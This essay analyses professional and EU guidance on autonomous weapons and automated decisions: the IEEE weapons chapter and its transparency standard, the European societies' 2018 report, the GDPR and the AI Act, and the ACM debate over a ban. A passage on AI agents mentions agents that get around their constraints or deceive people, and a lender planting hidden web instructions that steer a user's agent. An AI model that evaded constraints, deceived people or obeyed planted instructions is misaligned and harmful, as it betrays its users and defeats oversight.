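A small autonomous weapon with no pilot and no radio link may leave nothing to connect it with the people who sent it. The committee thought this would tempt governments and others to use force secretly. It proposed identification marks outside and inside the weapon and in its software. These would help to trace stolen or resold weapons, but would do little against a government that wants to deny an attack, since it would order unmarked weapons.

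The committee worried about proliferation for similar reasons. It imagined a warlord who picks out members of a rival tribe by their Facebook interests, DNA, phones or looks. It wrote that designers have a duty to know their customers and to consider foreseeable misuse and the consequences of publishing their research. It also suggested looking into "cryptographic chain authorization". Presumably a weapon with this feature would fire only after receiving digitally signed approval from everyone whose consent is required, so a thief could not use it. The feature would not stop a dictator who bought the weapon legally, because he would hold all the keys.

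To slow down conflicts between autonomous weapons, the committee suggested limits on ammunition and on how many weapons can work together, ways for enemies to communicate, and "circuit breakers". On stock exchanges, circuit breakers halt trading when prices fall too far, which works because the exchange can stop every trader at once. No comparable authority can stop two armies, and an army that paused its own weapons while the enemy's kept firing would be vulnerable. A circuit breaker for war would therefore need an agreement between the two sides, probably with some way to verify it. The committee called for further research on escalation and wanted such safeguards to come before any design work.

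### What an engineer should refuse to do

The chapter opens with professional codes of ethics. The committee saw a loophole in these codes because they govern members' conduct, such as being honest with clients, refusing bribes and respecting colleagues, but seldom what members make. An engineer could follow such a code and still spend her career on a weapon that seeks out and attacks people. The committee wanted societies to extend their codes to a member's choice to work on technology "deemed threatening to humanity", and to give members somewhere to ask whether a project breaks humanitarian or human rights law. For further reading, it listed the 2015 open letter and a 2014 announcement by the company Clearpath Robotics that it opposed killer robots.

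The recommendation does not say who makes this judgment. An American missile engineer may think her work protects humanity, and a society with members in 160 countries would find it hard to rule that she is wrong. An advice service for members seems more practical, because it only needs lawyers who can explain the existing law. It would also help engineers who are uneasy about a project but do not know whether their unease has a legal basis. The ACM, the main society for computer scientists, was revising its own code at about the same time.

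At the end of the chapter, the committee discussed engineers who contribute only a part. If an engineer improves the tracking of moving objects, her work may end up in a football broadcast or a missile. The committee wrote that she should find out who is paying, what they intend to do with the technology and how others could foreseeably misuse it. If she knows that her work will support a semi-autonomous weapon, in which a person makes the decision, this "may act as a justification".

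That concession would reassure many people in the arms industry, but it depends on a human really making the decision. An operator who presses an approval button every time without thinking would satisfy the wording. The committee's discussion of the lorry and the bus shows how much more an engineer would have to ask before relying on it.

### The second draft

The second draft kept the chapter's title and most of its subjects. The largest change was in the opening recommendations. In 2016 the committee had asked technical organisations to accept that meaningful human control benefits society. In 2017 it asked them to promote measures to help ensure that control. The committee recommended that weapons have audit trails and that learning systems be able to explain their reasoning to operators. It also recommended that the human operators responsible be clearly identifiable and that the weapons'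 autonomous functions be predictable to them. The people who create the technology should understand its implications, it said, and professional codes should cover systems intended to cause harm.

Engineers can act on this list more easily than on the earlier appeal. The committee also dropped the claim that audit trails ensure control and wrote only that they would help.

One of the two new issues was legal review. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The committee recommended considering a review whenever someone adds automated targeting or firing to an existing weapon. Otherwise an army could approve a remotely piloted drone, later install software that chooses targets, and treat the modified drone as already approved.

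The other new issue was the use of autonomous weapons by police forces and private security companies. Police normally work under stricter rules on lethal force than armies do, so a weapon that a state may lawfully use against enemy soldiers could be illegal against a bank robber. The Geneva talks concern war, but IEEE's committees addressed engineers, so they could also consider uses outside the diplomats' mandate.

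The intended readership had also widened. In 2016 IEEE's mission was to educate every "technologist", a term it used to include universities and companies. The second version's summary replaced "technologist" with "stakeholder", and IEEE added governments to the list.

### What outsiders objected to

IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces the comments on the second draft as IEEE received them. The list of contributors has about 70 entries, 16 of them from groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia. Others are from Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and Reyes Jiménez-Segovia, a doctoral researcher in Seville who studied autonomous weapons and humanitarian law. No entry is identified as coming from a defence ministry or an arms manufacturer, so the document does not show whether such organisations objected to the weapons chapter.

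Several general criticisms apply to weapons, though the critics had other systems in mind. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, thought the whole approach relied too much on an industry's good intentions. He cited banking, car manufacturing and tobacco as industries where self-regulation had failed, and he wanted unbiased outside checks. His criticism fits the weapons chapter well, because a manufacturer could adopt every recommendation on audit trails and still be the only one to read the records.

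Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, disagreed with the authors more fundamentally. He wanted engineers to make machines as ethically neutral as possible and let users enter their own values as settings. He compared such machines to a knife, which can do good or harm depending entirely on who holds it. The weapons committee had started from the opposite view, that engineers are responsible for what they make.

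Vlad's practical reason was that ethical norms vary around the world and suppliers sell everywhere, so nobody can build in one set of values that suits all customers. That is sensible for many products, but the comparison with a knife fails for a machine that chooses its own victims, because a knife's owner has to decide on each stab. If an autonomous weapon has a setting for how many civilian deaths to accept, the engineer who designed its range has already made a moral decision, even if a general picks the number.

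Vlad's argument about explanations was stronger. Designers can publish every number in a neural network without helping readers understand it, and people often use AI because a problem is too complex for them. He concluded that it may be impossible to make the behaviour of some advanced systems understandable. He thought the people affected should weigh the risks against the benefits once they know the facts. That could work for a medical scanner, since a patient can agree to rely on a program that nobody fully understands. But people near a military target cannot give that consent, so the difficulty of understanding such a system counts against using it in a weapon.

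Karen Rivoire, a human resources executive, suggested adding the question "what will we not do?" to the principles. She thought a page of such questions would change behaviour more than a full report. The committee had answered that question for weapons in 2016, but deep inside a document of more than 100 pages.

The weapons committee revised its chapter after the first round of comments, which may account for some of the changes in the second draft. The second round led to no visible changes because the next edition has no weapons chapter.

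### The missing chapter

The 2019 version, the first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, has 11 chapters, including ones on law, policy, well-being and personal data, but none on weapons. In the acknowledgements, IEEE thanked three committees, including Asaro's, whose chapters it could not include "for timing reasons". One of the other two had written about extended reality (technologies such as virtual reality headsets), and the other about the safety of future AI systems with general intelligence.

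IEEE described the work of all three committees as ongoing. Once the chapters had "completed their review and been accepted by IEEE", they could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or in another IEEE publication. The weapons chapter therefore still needed IEEE's acceptance in 2019. Nothing in this explanation suggests that IEEE had objected to its content, and the other two chapters, which had little to do with arms manufacturing, were left out of the edition for the same stated reason.

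Some of the committee's concerns remain in general terms. The summary of the law chapter recommends that governments and industry identify decisions "that should never be delegated" to autonomous systems and adopt rules to keep those decisions under effective human control. It does not name the decision to kill as one of them. Another general principle requires creators to guard against misuse of their systems.

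The statement that it is unethical to design autonomous weapons against people comes from a draft that IEEE issued for discussion in 2016. The edition that IEEE presents as the finished work does not include that chapter, which matters a great deal to anyone citing IEEE on weapons. In 2024 another IEEE group published a white paper on human decisions in military systems that takes a different approach.

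### Whose opinion is it?

Even the finished edition does not state IEEE's position. A notice on its contents page says the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the official policy of IEEE or their institutions. IEEE published it "under the auspices" of the Global Initiative to further public understanding. It is a committee report, in the terms used for other societies' documents.

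The notice is in some tension with IEEE's description of the edition as a distillation of "the consensus of its vast community of creators". More than a thousand people helped to write, edit or review the edition, which is a lot for a work of this kind. But they chose to take part, many did not belong to IEEE, and their number is small compared with IEEE's 400,000 members. Their consensus is therefore weak evidence of what the membership thinks.

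The disclaimer weakens the weapons chapter most in diplomacy. If an ambassador in Geneva quotes it as the view of the world's engineers, an opponent can rebut the claim just by reading out the disclaimer. A position statement by IEEE's board would not have that weakness.

IEEE's board would have found it very hard to adopt anything like the chapter on behalf of such a varied membership. A text that all the members could accept would probably say that autonomous weapons must comply with the law, which no government disputes. Because the committee spoke only for itself, it could call a whole class of weapons unethical, describe engineers' share of the responsibility and propose specific circuits and records, which gave critics a definite claim to attack.

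Readers may also mistake the work for IEEE's official position, because the name "IEEE Global Initiative" appears throughout it, while the disclaimer is a short notice on the contents page. A campaigner's argument gains respectability from IEEE's name without having persuaded the society's members. The argument still deserves consideration, but there is reason to judge it by its content.

### From guidelines to standards

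The Global Initiative's second task was to propose formal standards. IEEE numbered these from P7000 upwards, where P marks a project that has not yet become a standard. It had approved three projects by the time of the first draft and 11 by the end of 2017. They cover subjects such as privacy, biased algorithms, pupils' data, and "nudges", the hints software uses to steer its users.

None of the 11 projects on IEEE's list is about weapons. The weapons committee had asked for standard tests for autonomous weapons, and the closest projects are general ones on transparency (P7001) and failing safely (P7009). Engineers could apply either to a weapon, with some difficulty.

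The transparency project became a published standard, IEEE 7001, in 2022. Winfield led the group that wrote it. Under the standard, five groups need different forms of transparency: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. For each group, the standard sets levels from zero (no transparency) to five, with requirements that an assessor can check.

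At the lowest level above zero, users of a care robot get documents that explain how it works and what it will do in typical situations. At a higher level, a user can ask the robot why it has just done something and get an immediate answer. At a higher level still, she can ask what it would do in a situation that has not arisen. Buyers can use the scales to specify how transparent a new system should be, and assessors can use them to measure an existing one. The standard does not set one level for every machine, because a surgical robot needs to be more transparent than a vacuum cleaner.

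IEEE 7001 is a standard for autonomous systems in general, so an army could include the standard's requirements in a contract for a weapon. But IEEE did not design it for weapons, and some of the requirements would be hard to meet. A Harpy is destroyed when it attacks a radar, so a user cannot query it afterwards about why it attacked. For accident investigators to have its records, it would need to transmit them before impact, over a radio link that the enemy might jam or intercept. An army also has obvious reasons not to explain its weapons to bystanders in enemy territory.

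A weapon could do well on most of these scales, leaving a clear account of what it did and why, and still choose and kill people by itself. A transparency standard cannot determine whether a human should have made the decision. The committee answered that question in the chapter that IEEE left out.

The fail-safe project raises a similar difficulty. In 2017, IEEE described its purpose as measuring how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. Commenting on the second draft, Vlad pointed out that stopping is not always safe. An aircraft whose flight computer shuts down may crash, so it needs a reduced mode in which it keeps flying. With a weapon, people first have to agree on whose safety they mean. If a Phalanx shuts down when its sensors give conflicting readings, it will not fire on a passing airliner, but it may let a missile through to the ship. An engineer can design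 it to shut down or to keep operating, but a standard for failing safely does not settle which is right.

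## The European computing societies' report on automated decisions, 2018

While IEEE's volunteers were still revising their guidelines, two European computing bodies published *When Computers Decide* (Larus, Hankin and colleagues, 2018), a short report on decisions that software makes without human involvement. Its ten recommendations to European policymakers cover subjects from fairness and liability to school lessons, but none concerns weapons.

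### Who wrote it, and for whom

The two bodies were Informatics Europe, an association of university computing departments and research laboratories, and the policy committee of the ACM Europe Council, which deals with European governments on the ACM's behalf. The 11 authors worked in eight countries, ten of them at universities or research institutes and one, Oliver Grau, at the chip maker Intel. Most were computer scientists, but Siri Granum Carson is a philosopher and Markus Christen specialises in ethics. None was primarily a lawyer or an economist, although the report covers law and economics. The authors did not explain how they divided the work or settled disagreements, and they reported no survey or public consultation.

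The report has stronger institutional backing than IEEE's guidelines. The board of Informatics Europe, the ACM Europe Council and its policy committee all endorsed it, as did ERCIM, a consortium of European research institutes, which makes it close to a position statement. But ACM (2018) said in a notice on its press release that the policy committee's statements "do not necessarily represent the views of the Association", so the report does not commit the ACM worldwide. Informatics Europe's members are more than 120 institutions in 30 countries, and its board could not claim to know what their researchers thought.

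### Why a learned decision differs from a programmed one

A programmer might write a rule that refuses any loan whose yearly repayments exceed a third of the applicant's income. If the rule wrongly rejects someone, another programmer can find the line and change it. In machine learning, instead of writing a rule, developers give a computer the records of past borrowers, and the computer adjusts the numbers in a formula until its predictions match who repaid as closely as possible.

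Larus and colleagues illustrated the idea with used cars. A straight line fitted to a plot of car prices against mileage predicts the price of a car that is not on the chart. A curve might fit better, and adding the make and engine size would improve the predictions. A deep neural network extends this to a formula so large that developers can learn little about what it will do by reading it, so they have to run it to find out.

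Learned models are harder to test than ordinary software. Engineers can check ordinary software one component at a time before they put it together, but they can test a learned model only as a whole, and it has too many possible inputs to try them all. Small changes in an input can also have large effects. The report includes a photograph of a slightly defaced stop sign that a machine-learned system had read as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

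The contrast is weaker in lending than in driving. Many lenders use scorecards that are not much more complicated than the line through the car prices, and a clerk can read off how many points a steady job is worth. The authors allowed for this by writing that many, but not all, learned systems are black boxes.

### What the authors made of it

Larus and colleagues make their strictest demand in the legal analysis, where they set three conditions for complex systems that decide without human involvement. "Accountability" means that everyone from the creator to the user must answer for their part in the process. "Traceability" means that the system must be able to show, with evidence, why it chose one decision over others. "Responsibility" means that the system and the people behind it must be socially and legally responsible for the decision. Making the machine itself responsible raises the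 same problem as the Royal Academy of Engineering's "robotic person".

Traceability matters most of the three conditions because it conflicts with the report's description of the technology. The report calls inexplicability "fundamental" to many models, deep neural networks in particular. If that is true and decisions must be traceable, a deep network should not decide anything important alone until researchers learn how to explain it. The report does not recommend this. It offers the three conditions as a basis for debate and leaves most other legal questions open, including whether an automated system could sign a contract, pay tax or claim freedom of expression.

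The report argued that testing cannot show that a system will behave well in an ethical dilemma, because such dilemmas are rare and seldom appear in the training data. It warned against the danger of trying to "outsource" ethical questions to expert committees, but it also recommended setting up ethics committees. The two positions are compatible if the committees advise and designers still do their own ethical thinking, which seems to be what the report meant.

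The societies' main example was the self-driving car. A German government commission had concluded in 2017 that automated driving is justified only if it reduces the harm from accidents. But the societies pointed out that it is difficult to show that driverless cars save lives before large numbers of them are on the road. They suggested a standard catalogue of test scenarios, but admitted that it did not exist and that nobody knew who would maintain it.

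The report's economic analysis focused on who bears the cost of progress. American industrial production in 2016 was 47% higher than 20 years earlier and used 29% less labour, so output per unit of labour had roughly doubled. The report attributed this to automation, though foreign trade probably played a part too. It predicted that automated decisions would next affect skilled and well-paid jobs, and that retraining would be expensive.

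The societies also worried about people who supervise machines, the problem that Horvitz illustrated with China Airlines Flight 006. They cited the inquiry into the crash of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009, whose crew did not understand what the aircraft was doing after the autopilot disconnected. Google had responded to a similar problem in its self-driving cars by proposing to remove the controls. The societies were also concerned that Facebook's news feed selects items that fit a user's existing opinions and filters out competing ones.

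The educational analysis contains advice that is still sound. People are used to computers that hardly ever get a sum wrong, and they should not trust systems that learn from examples as much.

### The ten recommendations

In plain words, the authors asked European policymakers to do the following:

1. Set standards to make automated decisions fair, and involve industry, governments, researchers and citizens in writing them.
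2. Create ethics committees in each country and at EU level, and consider a new European agency to oversee these systems.
3. Teach designers to build social values, and the ethical priorities of users, into every part of a system.
4. Define who is legally responsible for automated decisions, and reconsider the disclaimers by which software companies reject all liability.
5. Study the economic effects, including lost jobs, and try to limit the disruption.
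6. Require organisations to tell users clearly what data they collect and what they will do with it.
7. Spend much more public money on non-commercial research, with better ways of explaining automated decisions as a priority.
8. Teach every university student what machine learning can do.
9. Teach technical students ethics and critical thinking as well, and introduce automated decisions in secondary schools.
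10. Help the public to understand the technology, mainly through the press, including its use to shape opinion.

### What a lender would have to do

In one example from the report, a lender refuses an applicant because she earns £30,000. Four of the recommendations would affect the lender directly.

The first would require the lender to meet a standard of fairness, but the report does not define fairness, and the choice of definition makes a large difference. A lender might have 100 applicants from each of two districts, of whom 80 in one and 60 in the other would repay the loan. If it could predict this perfectly, it would approve 80 and 60, and people in the second district could complain that it refused them twice as often. To approve equal numbers, it would have to refuse people who would have repaid or lend to people who would not. Somebody has to choose between these ideas of fairness,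 however accurate the software is.

Recommendation 3 applies earlier, when the lender designs the system. Its staff might ask applicants what they care about and learn that many want a chance to correct wrong information before the decision. The staff could then add a step that shows each applicant the figures the software will use. They might also leave out postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

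The fourth recommendation would matter most if the software had a fault, such as reading the applicant's monthly salary as her yearly income. The supplier's licence probably disclaims all liability, so the lender would bear the cost of any claim. If lawmakers restricted such disclaimers, the supplier would have more reason to find the fault first. The lender would also need records showing why the software refused her instead of, say, offering a smaller loan.

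Under recommendation 6, the lender would have to tell her, briefly and clearly, what information it collects, including any data it buys about her shopping, and how it will use that information.

None of this would entitle her to learn why the lender refused her. Larus and colleagues did describe a way to tell her, called a counterfactual explanation. The lender's software looks for the smallest change in her details that would reverse the decision, and the lender tells her, for example, that an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan. She learns something useful without having to understand the formula. But paying off a credit card might also have been enough, and the lender chooses which change to mention. The explanation also does not show her whether the formula is fair. Larus and colleagues recommended only more research on explanations, and did not propose a right to receive one,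 to have a person review the case or to appeal.

### What EU law gives the borrower

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) helps the applicant more. It took effect on 25 May 2018, about eleven weeks after the report was published. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

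The report gives the right in Article 22 as its reason for considering uses of automated decisions that do not involve personal information, such as playing games. This is an odd conclusion, and the report does not keep to it, since it also discusses loans, criminal sentences and news feeds, which all involve personal information. Article 22's exceptions also allow many automated decisions about people, and recommendations would have been most useful for those.

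Experts disagreed about whether the GDPR requires an explanation. Larus and colleagues thought it unclear. A column promoting the report in Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, stated flatly that it does. The EU's Court of Justice came closer to the column's view in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation, might be.

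In an earlier case about lenders that buy scores from a credit agency, the court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company therefore cannot easily avoid Article 22 by having an employee pass on the computer's answer.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system more than the individual decision. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except software used to detect fraud. The supplier will have to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The lender will have to assign that oversight to competent staff. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

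The Act matches the report's first two recommendations most closely. It relies on technical standards to define many of its requirements, and the European Commission now has an AI Office, although national authorities do most of the supervision of high-risk systems. The Act does not settle who pays when an application is wrongly refused. The EU's revised law on defective products covers software, but it compensates for injury and damage to property or data, not for a refused loan. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025.

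### Weapons in the report and in the AI Act

The authors raised killing in war twice and the regulation of autonomous weapons once, each time as a question. They asked whether it is acceptable for machines to decide to kill people, "even if this decision is made in the context of a war". They also listed how international law should regulate autonomous weapons among the legal issues for lawmakers. They did not try to answer either question, and they called the question about killing an "extreme example" before moving on to cars and bias.

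The report's three conditions could nevertheless apply to a weapon, because the group wrote them for complex automated systems in general. If a drone selected a person to attack, they would require an explanation of why it chose that person over someone else. If the group had pursued this, it would have had to say whether any existing weapon meets the conditions. The group could have noticed this problem without military expertise, but its intended readers were mostly EU officials, and the EU has little power over its members' armies.

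The AI Act reflects the same division of powers. Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that member states are responsible for national security and that international law is the better framework for military AI.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The Act does not apply when an army buys software that recognises faces in drone footage, but it does apply if a police force later uses the same software to look for a suspect. The GDPR does not cover the army's use either, because it excludes national security and the EU's common defence policy.

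From the end of 2027, EU law will require human oversight of software that refuses a loan, but the AI Act contains no such requirement for software that picks targets for attack. The Act is therefore not evidence that Europe has regulated autonomous weapons. The law of war still applies to the attack, and a country can impose stricter rules on its own forces.

### Access to Brussels

The best-documented contact between the authors and policymakers is a one-hour panel discussion at a Brussels hotel on 15 March 2018. Informatics Europe (2018) listed two European Commission officials on the panel: Johannes Klumpers, who headed the Commission's scientific advice service, and Lucilla Sioli, its director for digital industry. Sioli later headed the AI Office. The report thus reached influential officials, but Informatics Europe recorded no commitment from them.

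Showing that the report had influence would take a Commission paper that cites it, or at least an idea in EU law that appeared in the report first. The obvious candidates do not meet the second condition. The EU had adopted Article 22 in 2016, and a 1995 data protection law already had a similar rule. The European Parliament had called for a European agency for robotics and AI in February 2017, a year before the report recommended one. The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018, less than six weeks after the panel, and its officials had presumably written most of it by the time the panel met.

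Other organisations were making similar demands. *Automated decision making and artificial intelligence* (2018), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, called for a right to contest automated decisions and compensation for victims. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for transparency and for humans who could overrule automated decisions, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Both went further than the report in protecting individuals. Penner's *European Union*, a chapter for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, described "scores" of pressure groups, professional societies and think tanks trying to reach the EU institutions. With so many groups involved, a resemblance between the report and a later law is poor evidence that the report led to the law.

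### From single decisions to AI agents

The 2018 report mostly concerns systems that receive data and return one decision, such as whether to approve a loan. An AI agent carries out a series of actions for its user. It might compare lenders, fill in the forms and accept an offer while the borrower is asleep.

The ACM's European policy committee addressed AI agents in October 2025 in *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* (Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues, 2025). The paper warned that agents can change unpredictably, interact with one another and "operate beyond meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on weapons. An agent with a badly specified goal may take dangerous shortcuts, get around its constraints or deceive people. The paper also listed cyberattacks and impersonation among the possible misuses.

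In 2018 Larus and colleagues asked whether an automated system acts as somebody's proxy and whether it can enter into a valid contract. These questions become practical, and liability becomes harder to assign, when an agent accepts a loan for someone. The simplest answer is to treat the agent as a tool, so that whatever it signs binds the borrower. That seems harsh if a dishonest lender hid instructions on its website that made the agent choose a bad offer. Such instructions mislead an agent roughly as the defaced stop sign misled the image recogniser, except that the person who planted them can profit from the mistake.

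Bellogín and colleagues saw the focus on products as the main weakness of current law. They wanted policymakers to replace static rules with "a dynamic governance regime" that continues while the agent is in use. According to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025), they called the AI Act a strong foundation but asked for amendments and additions. They also wanted to separate the drafting of laws from longer-term thinking about how agents will change culture and behaviour.

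Jun Pang, a co-author, explained the reasoning in the University of Luxembourg's *Agentic AI* (2026). Current rules assume that people can understand and manage a system's behaviour once it has been approved. But many of the difficulties begin after approval, because an agent may meet other agents or act in ways nobody foresaw during certification.

Pang is right about the difficulty but somewhat unfair to the Act, which already requires suppliers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. A substantial modification can also trigger a new assessment. The harder problem is that the Act classifies many systems by their intended purpose. A credit model has an intended purpose, but a general agent may arrange both a loan and a holiday, and its supplier may not have specifically intended either.

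The ACM's worldwide Technology Policy Council followed in 2026 with its own brief on agents that act for users. The council's TechBriefs are short bulletins that ACM says are meant mainly "to inform rather than advocate for specific policies", though some come close to advocacy. In its brief on generative AI, for example, the council favoured regulation at every stage from design to deployment. The European committee's request for supervision during operation goes further.

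By the middle of 2026, no major jurisdiction had issued guidance specifically on autonomous agents, according to Forkast's *What is agent compliance* (2026), and the EU's AI Office described its own thoughts on them as "only preliminary".

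## The ACM's debate on weapons work and its 2018 code of ethics

In 2018 the ACM's European committee raised killing in war only as a question, but members of the worldwide association had been arguing about it in print since December 2015, when *Communications of the ACM* ran a debate on whether states should ban autonomous weapons. A year later the ACM published the first draft of a new code of ethics, and readers asked what it would mean for members who write software for weapons.

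### Goose's case for a ban

Moshe Vardi, the magazine's editor-in-chief, presented the debate as a follow-up to that summer's open letter. Stephen Goose, who directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, argued for a ban, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued against one.

Goose had already made his case to AI researchers at AAAI's conference that January. In *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, Goose (2015) reminded them that the association's charter promotes the "responsible use" of AI and said a statement from AAAI opposing autonomous weapons would be "extremely influential". He did not ask the ACM for such a statement in his December article, which Human Rights Watch (2015) also published.

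Goose's main objection in both texts was moral. He argued that a machine that decides who dies has no compassion, which is one of the things that stop people from killing. He connected this to the Martens Clause, a passage in the Geneva Conventions and other treaties that appeals to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". As evidence of that conscience, he described the "visceral negative reaction" of most people he had spoken to. In January he had also cited an American poll in which two-thirds of those aware of the issue opposed the weapons, with the strongest opposition among soldiers, veterans and their families.

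That last finding is striking because soldiers have the most to gain from sending a machine in their place. But revulsion at a new technology can fade, so a poll taken early in a debate is a weak basis for a permanent ban.

Goose wanted a treaty before armies had the weapons, because a government that buys a weapon for one narrow purpose will be tempted to use it for others in the heat of battle. He cited the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. He admitted that nobody could prove whether engineers would ever solve the technical problems, but he thought this uncertainty justified acting early. This reasoning works only if waiting does little harm. If the weapons could save civilians, as Arkin believed, a ban would risk losing those lives.

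The comparison with lasers has another weakness. Wallach (2017), who supports a ban, noted in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a later article in the same magazine, that blinding lasers are fairly easy to define and that investigators can prove their use afterwards. An army, however, can add autonomy to almost any weapon and then conceal that feature.

The most practical part of Goose's proposal for the magazine's readers was a ban on research into technology that could only serve fully autonomous weapons, or that its developers explicitly intended for them. Very little computer science is useful only for weapons, so the first criterion would affect almost nobody. The second depends on developers' stated intentions, which a company can misstate.

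Anthony Fedanzo, a reader in California, thought anyone with modest skills could build a crude weapon from technology already in the public domain, which made its use by "ungoverned actors" almost inevitable. Joseph Saur, another reader, later wrote that a treaty between states would have no effect on groups such as ISIS. Both are right that no treaty would stop a militia from arming a hobby drone. But a treaty could still discourage arms companies from making such weapons by the million, and armed groups get many of their weapons from state stockpiles.

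### Arkin's more humane machine

In his half of *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, Arkin (2015) noted that human soldiers have slaughtered civilians for thousands of years, and he saw little hope of reforming them. Because their record is so poor, he thought it credible that robots might eventually do better, though he did not expect them to be perfect.

Arkin is best known for arguing that robots would stay calm, but he also gives other reasons. A robot does not have to protect itself, so when it is unsure about a target it can hold fire and accept the risk of being hit. It could have better sensors than a soldier and combine information from more sources before shooting. It could also watch the soldiers beside it and report their crimes. Finally, a designer could make it avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already believe.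 Arkin's example was the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter, and some reported that it was diving while the ship's instruments showed it climbing.

Arkin wanted armies to use the weapons only for particular missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the Korean border zone, and only in wars between states, where he expected fewer civilians nearby than in counterinsurgency. Armies would deploy them alongside soldiers, and people would be able to override them. He also supported a moratorium on development and deployment until the machines could do better than people, and said he would not oppose a ban if that proved impossible.

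Neither Goose nor Arkin wanted armies to field these weapons in 2015. Goose wanted a permanent ban, while Arkin would have lifted the prohibition given good evidence that the weapons spare civilians. Arkin's position is hard to carry out because he also wanted "a robust research agenda", and it is unclear how researchers could produce that evidence under a moratorium that stops them from developing the weapons.

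In the best reply, Bjarte Østvold, a reader in Oslo, wrote that Arkin's reasons were equally good reasons for putting automatic safeguards on weapons that people control. On the Vincennes, for example, a program that blocked the launch because the aircraft was climbing would have saved the passengers without being able to fire. A remotely operated robot can also wait and risk being shot, since its operator is somewhere safe. Autonomy mainly adds speed and the ability to work without a radio link. Those matter a great deal to an army, but they are not reasons to expect fewer civilian deaths. Arkin welcomed software that would give soldiers ethical advice, but he did not explain why such software would not be enough.

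Østvold also accused Arkin of assuming that only well-meaning forces would use the robots. Vardi accepted that careful design might save civilians, but he feared this would be "a minor goal at best" for military designers, whose main effort goes into making weapons more lethal.

William Fleischman of Villanova University objected that superior technology makes leaders more willing to go to war, citing the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. Arkin replied that this was true of any one-sided military advantage, so the logical remedy would be to stop all research into advanced military technology. He wrote that he would admire Fleischman for achieving that, but that civilians needed better protection in the meantime. Arkin's reply shows that the problem is not unique to robots, but it does not show that robots would save more people than the extra wars would kill.

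Fleischman was also offended by the word "humane", which his dictionary defined in terms of tenderness and compassion. This part of the dispute matters less, because a civilian who is spared survives whether or not the attacker feels compassion. The harder question is whether a machine can be relied on to spare anyone. In a separate paper, *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, Fleischman considered the idea of an "ethical controller" in software and concluded that it could not work.

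Arkin ended by challenging his colleagues that if they declared that machines could never behave better than soldiers, even in narrow situations, they would in effect be saying that AI was unattainable. But a researcher can believe in AI and still doubt that anyone can test an autonomous weapon properly, or that a general will use it as Arkin would.

### Are the words too vague?

Vardi, in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, thought that both sides relied on ideas that fail under close examination. His example was *The Terminator*, the 1984 film about a killer robot from the future. A computer network called Skynet, not the robot, chooses the target, Sarah Connor, and sends the robot after her. Vardi wrote that the Terminator is therefore not autonomous and could even be called a "fire-and-forget" weapon, like a guided missile.

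The example is clever, but it shows less than he thought. Although it may be unclear whether Skynet or the robot is the autonomous component, if we count them as a single system, that system selects and attacks Sarah Connor without any human taking part.

Vardi's objection to Goose's moral line is more serious. Goose spoke of handing life-and-death decisions to machines, as if people now made all of them. In a modern war, an attack may follow from a satellite image, a program that flags a vehicle, an officer who approves an area and a missile that picks out a shape. Vardi thought it nearly impossible to say which of these caused the death. But courts often have to assign responsibility for accidents to which many people and machines contributed. And if armies already cannot tell who decided to kill someone, that is a reason to keep the distinction and require a person to decide.

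Goose had answered complaints about vagueness in January, when he told AAAI that diplomats agree on the definitions in a treaty last, after years of meetings. Wallach, who had testified at the UN talks in April 2016, went further and proposed starting from a moral principle: "Only moral agents should make life and death decisions about humans." States could then settle the borderline cases and allow exceptions, such as for systems that shoot down missiles. Anyone who wanted an exception would have to show that the weapon was controllable.

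Wallach also described a hard borderline case. An army uses satellite navigation to send a walking robot loaded with explosives to a military outpost, which becomes a makeshift hospital while the robot is on its way. The robot could do something terrible without any intelligence, and a strict rule would require someone to check the site just before the explosion. But the same rule would cover many cruise missiles, which states have no intention of giving up. Wallach's principle is a sensible starting point, but governments will want to know which of their weapons it covers before they sign anything, and that raises Vardi's problem again.

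Vardi called the debate "a very positive development" and believed it was the first time computing researchers had publicly confronted such a serious issue. Neither he nor the ACM took a side.

### How the ACM revised its code

Østvold thought the ACM already had an answer in its code of ethics. The 1992 version began with the duties to contribute to human well-being and to avoid harm to others. He asked members to reread it and consider whether they should be working on autonomous weapons, "or even on any kind of weapon". Vardi replied that, according to just war theory, war is sometimes not the worst option, and that computing would not be exempt from military use. This did not fully answer Østvold, since a programmer who accepts that some wars are just still has to decide whether to take a particular job.

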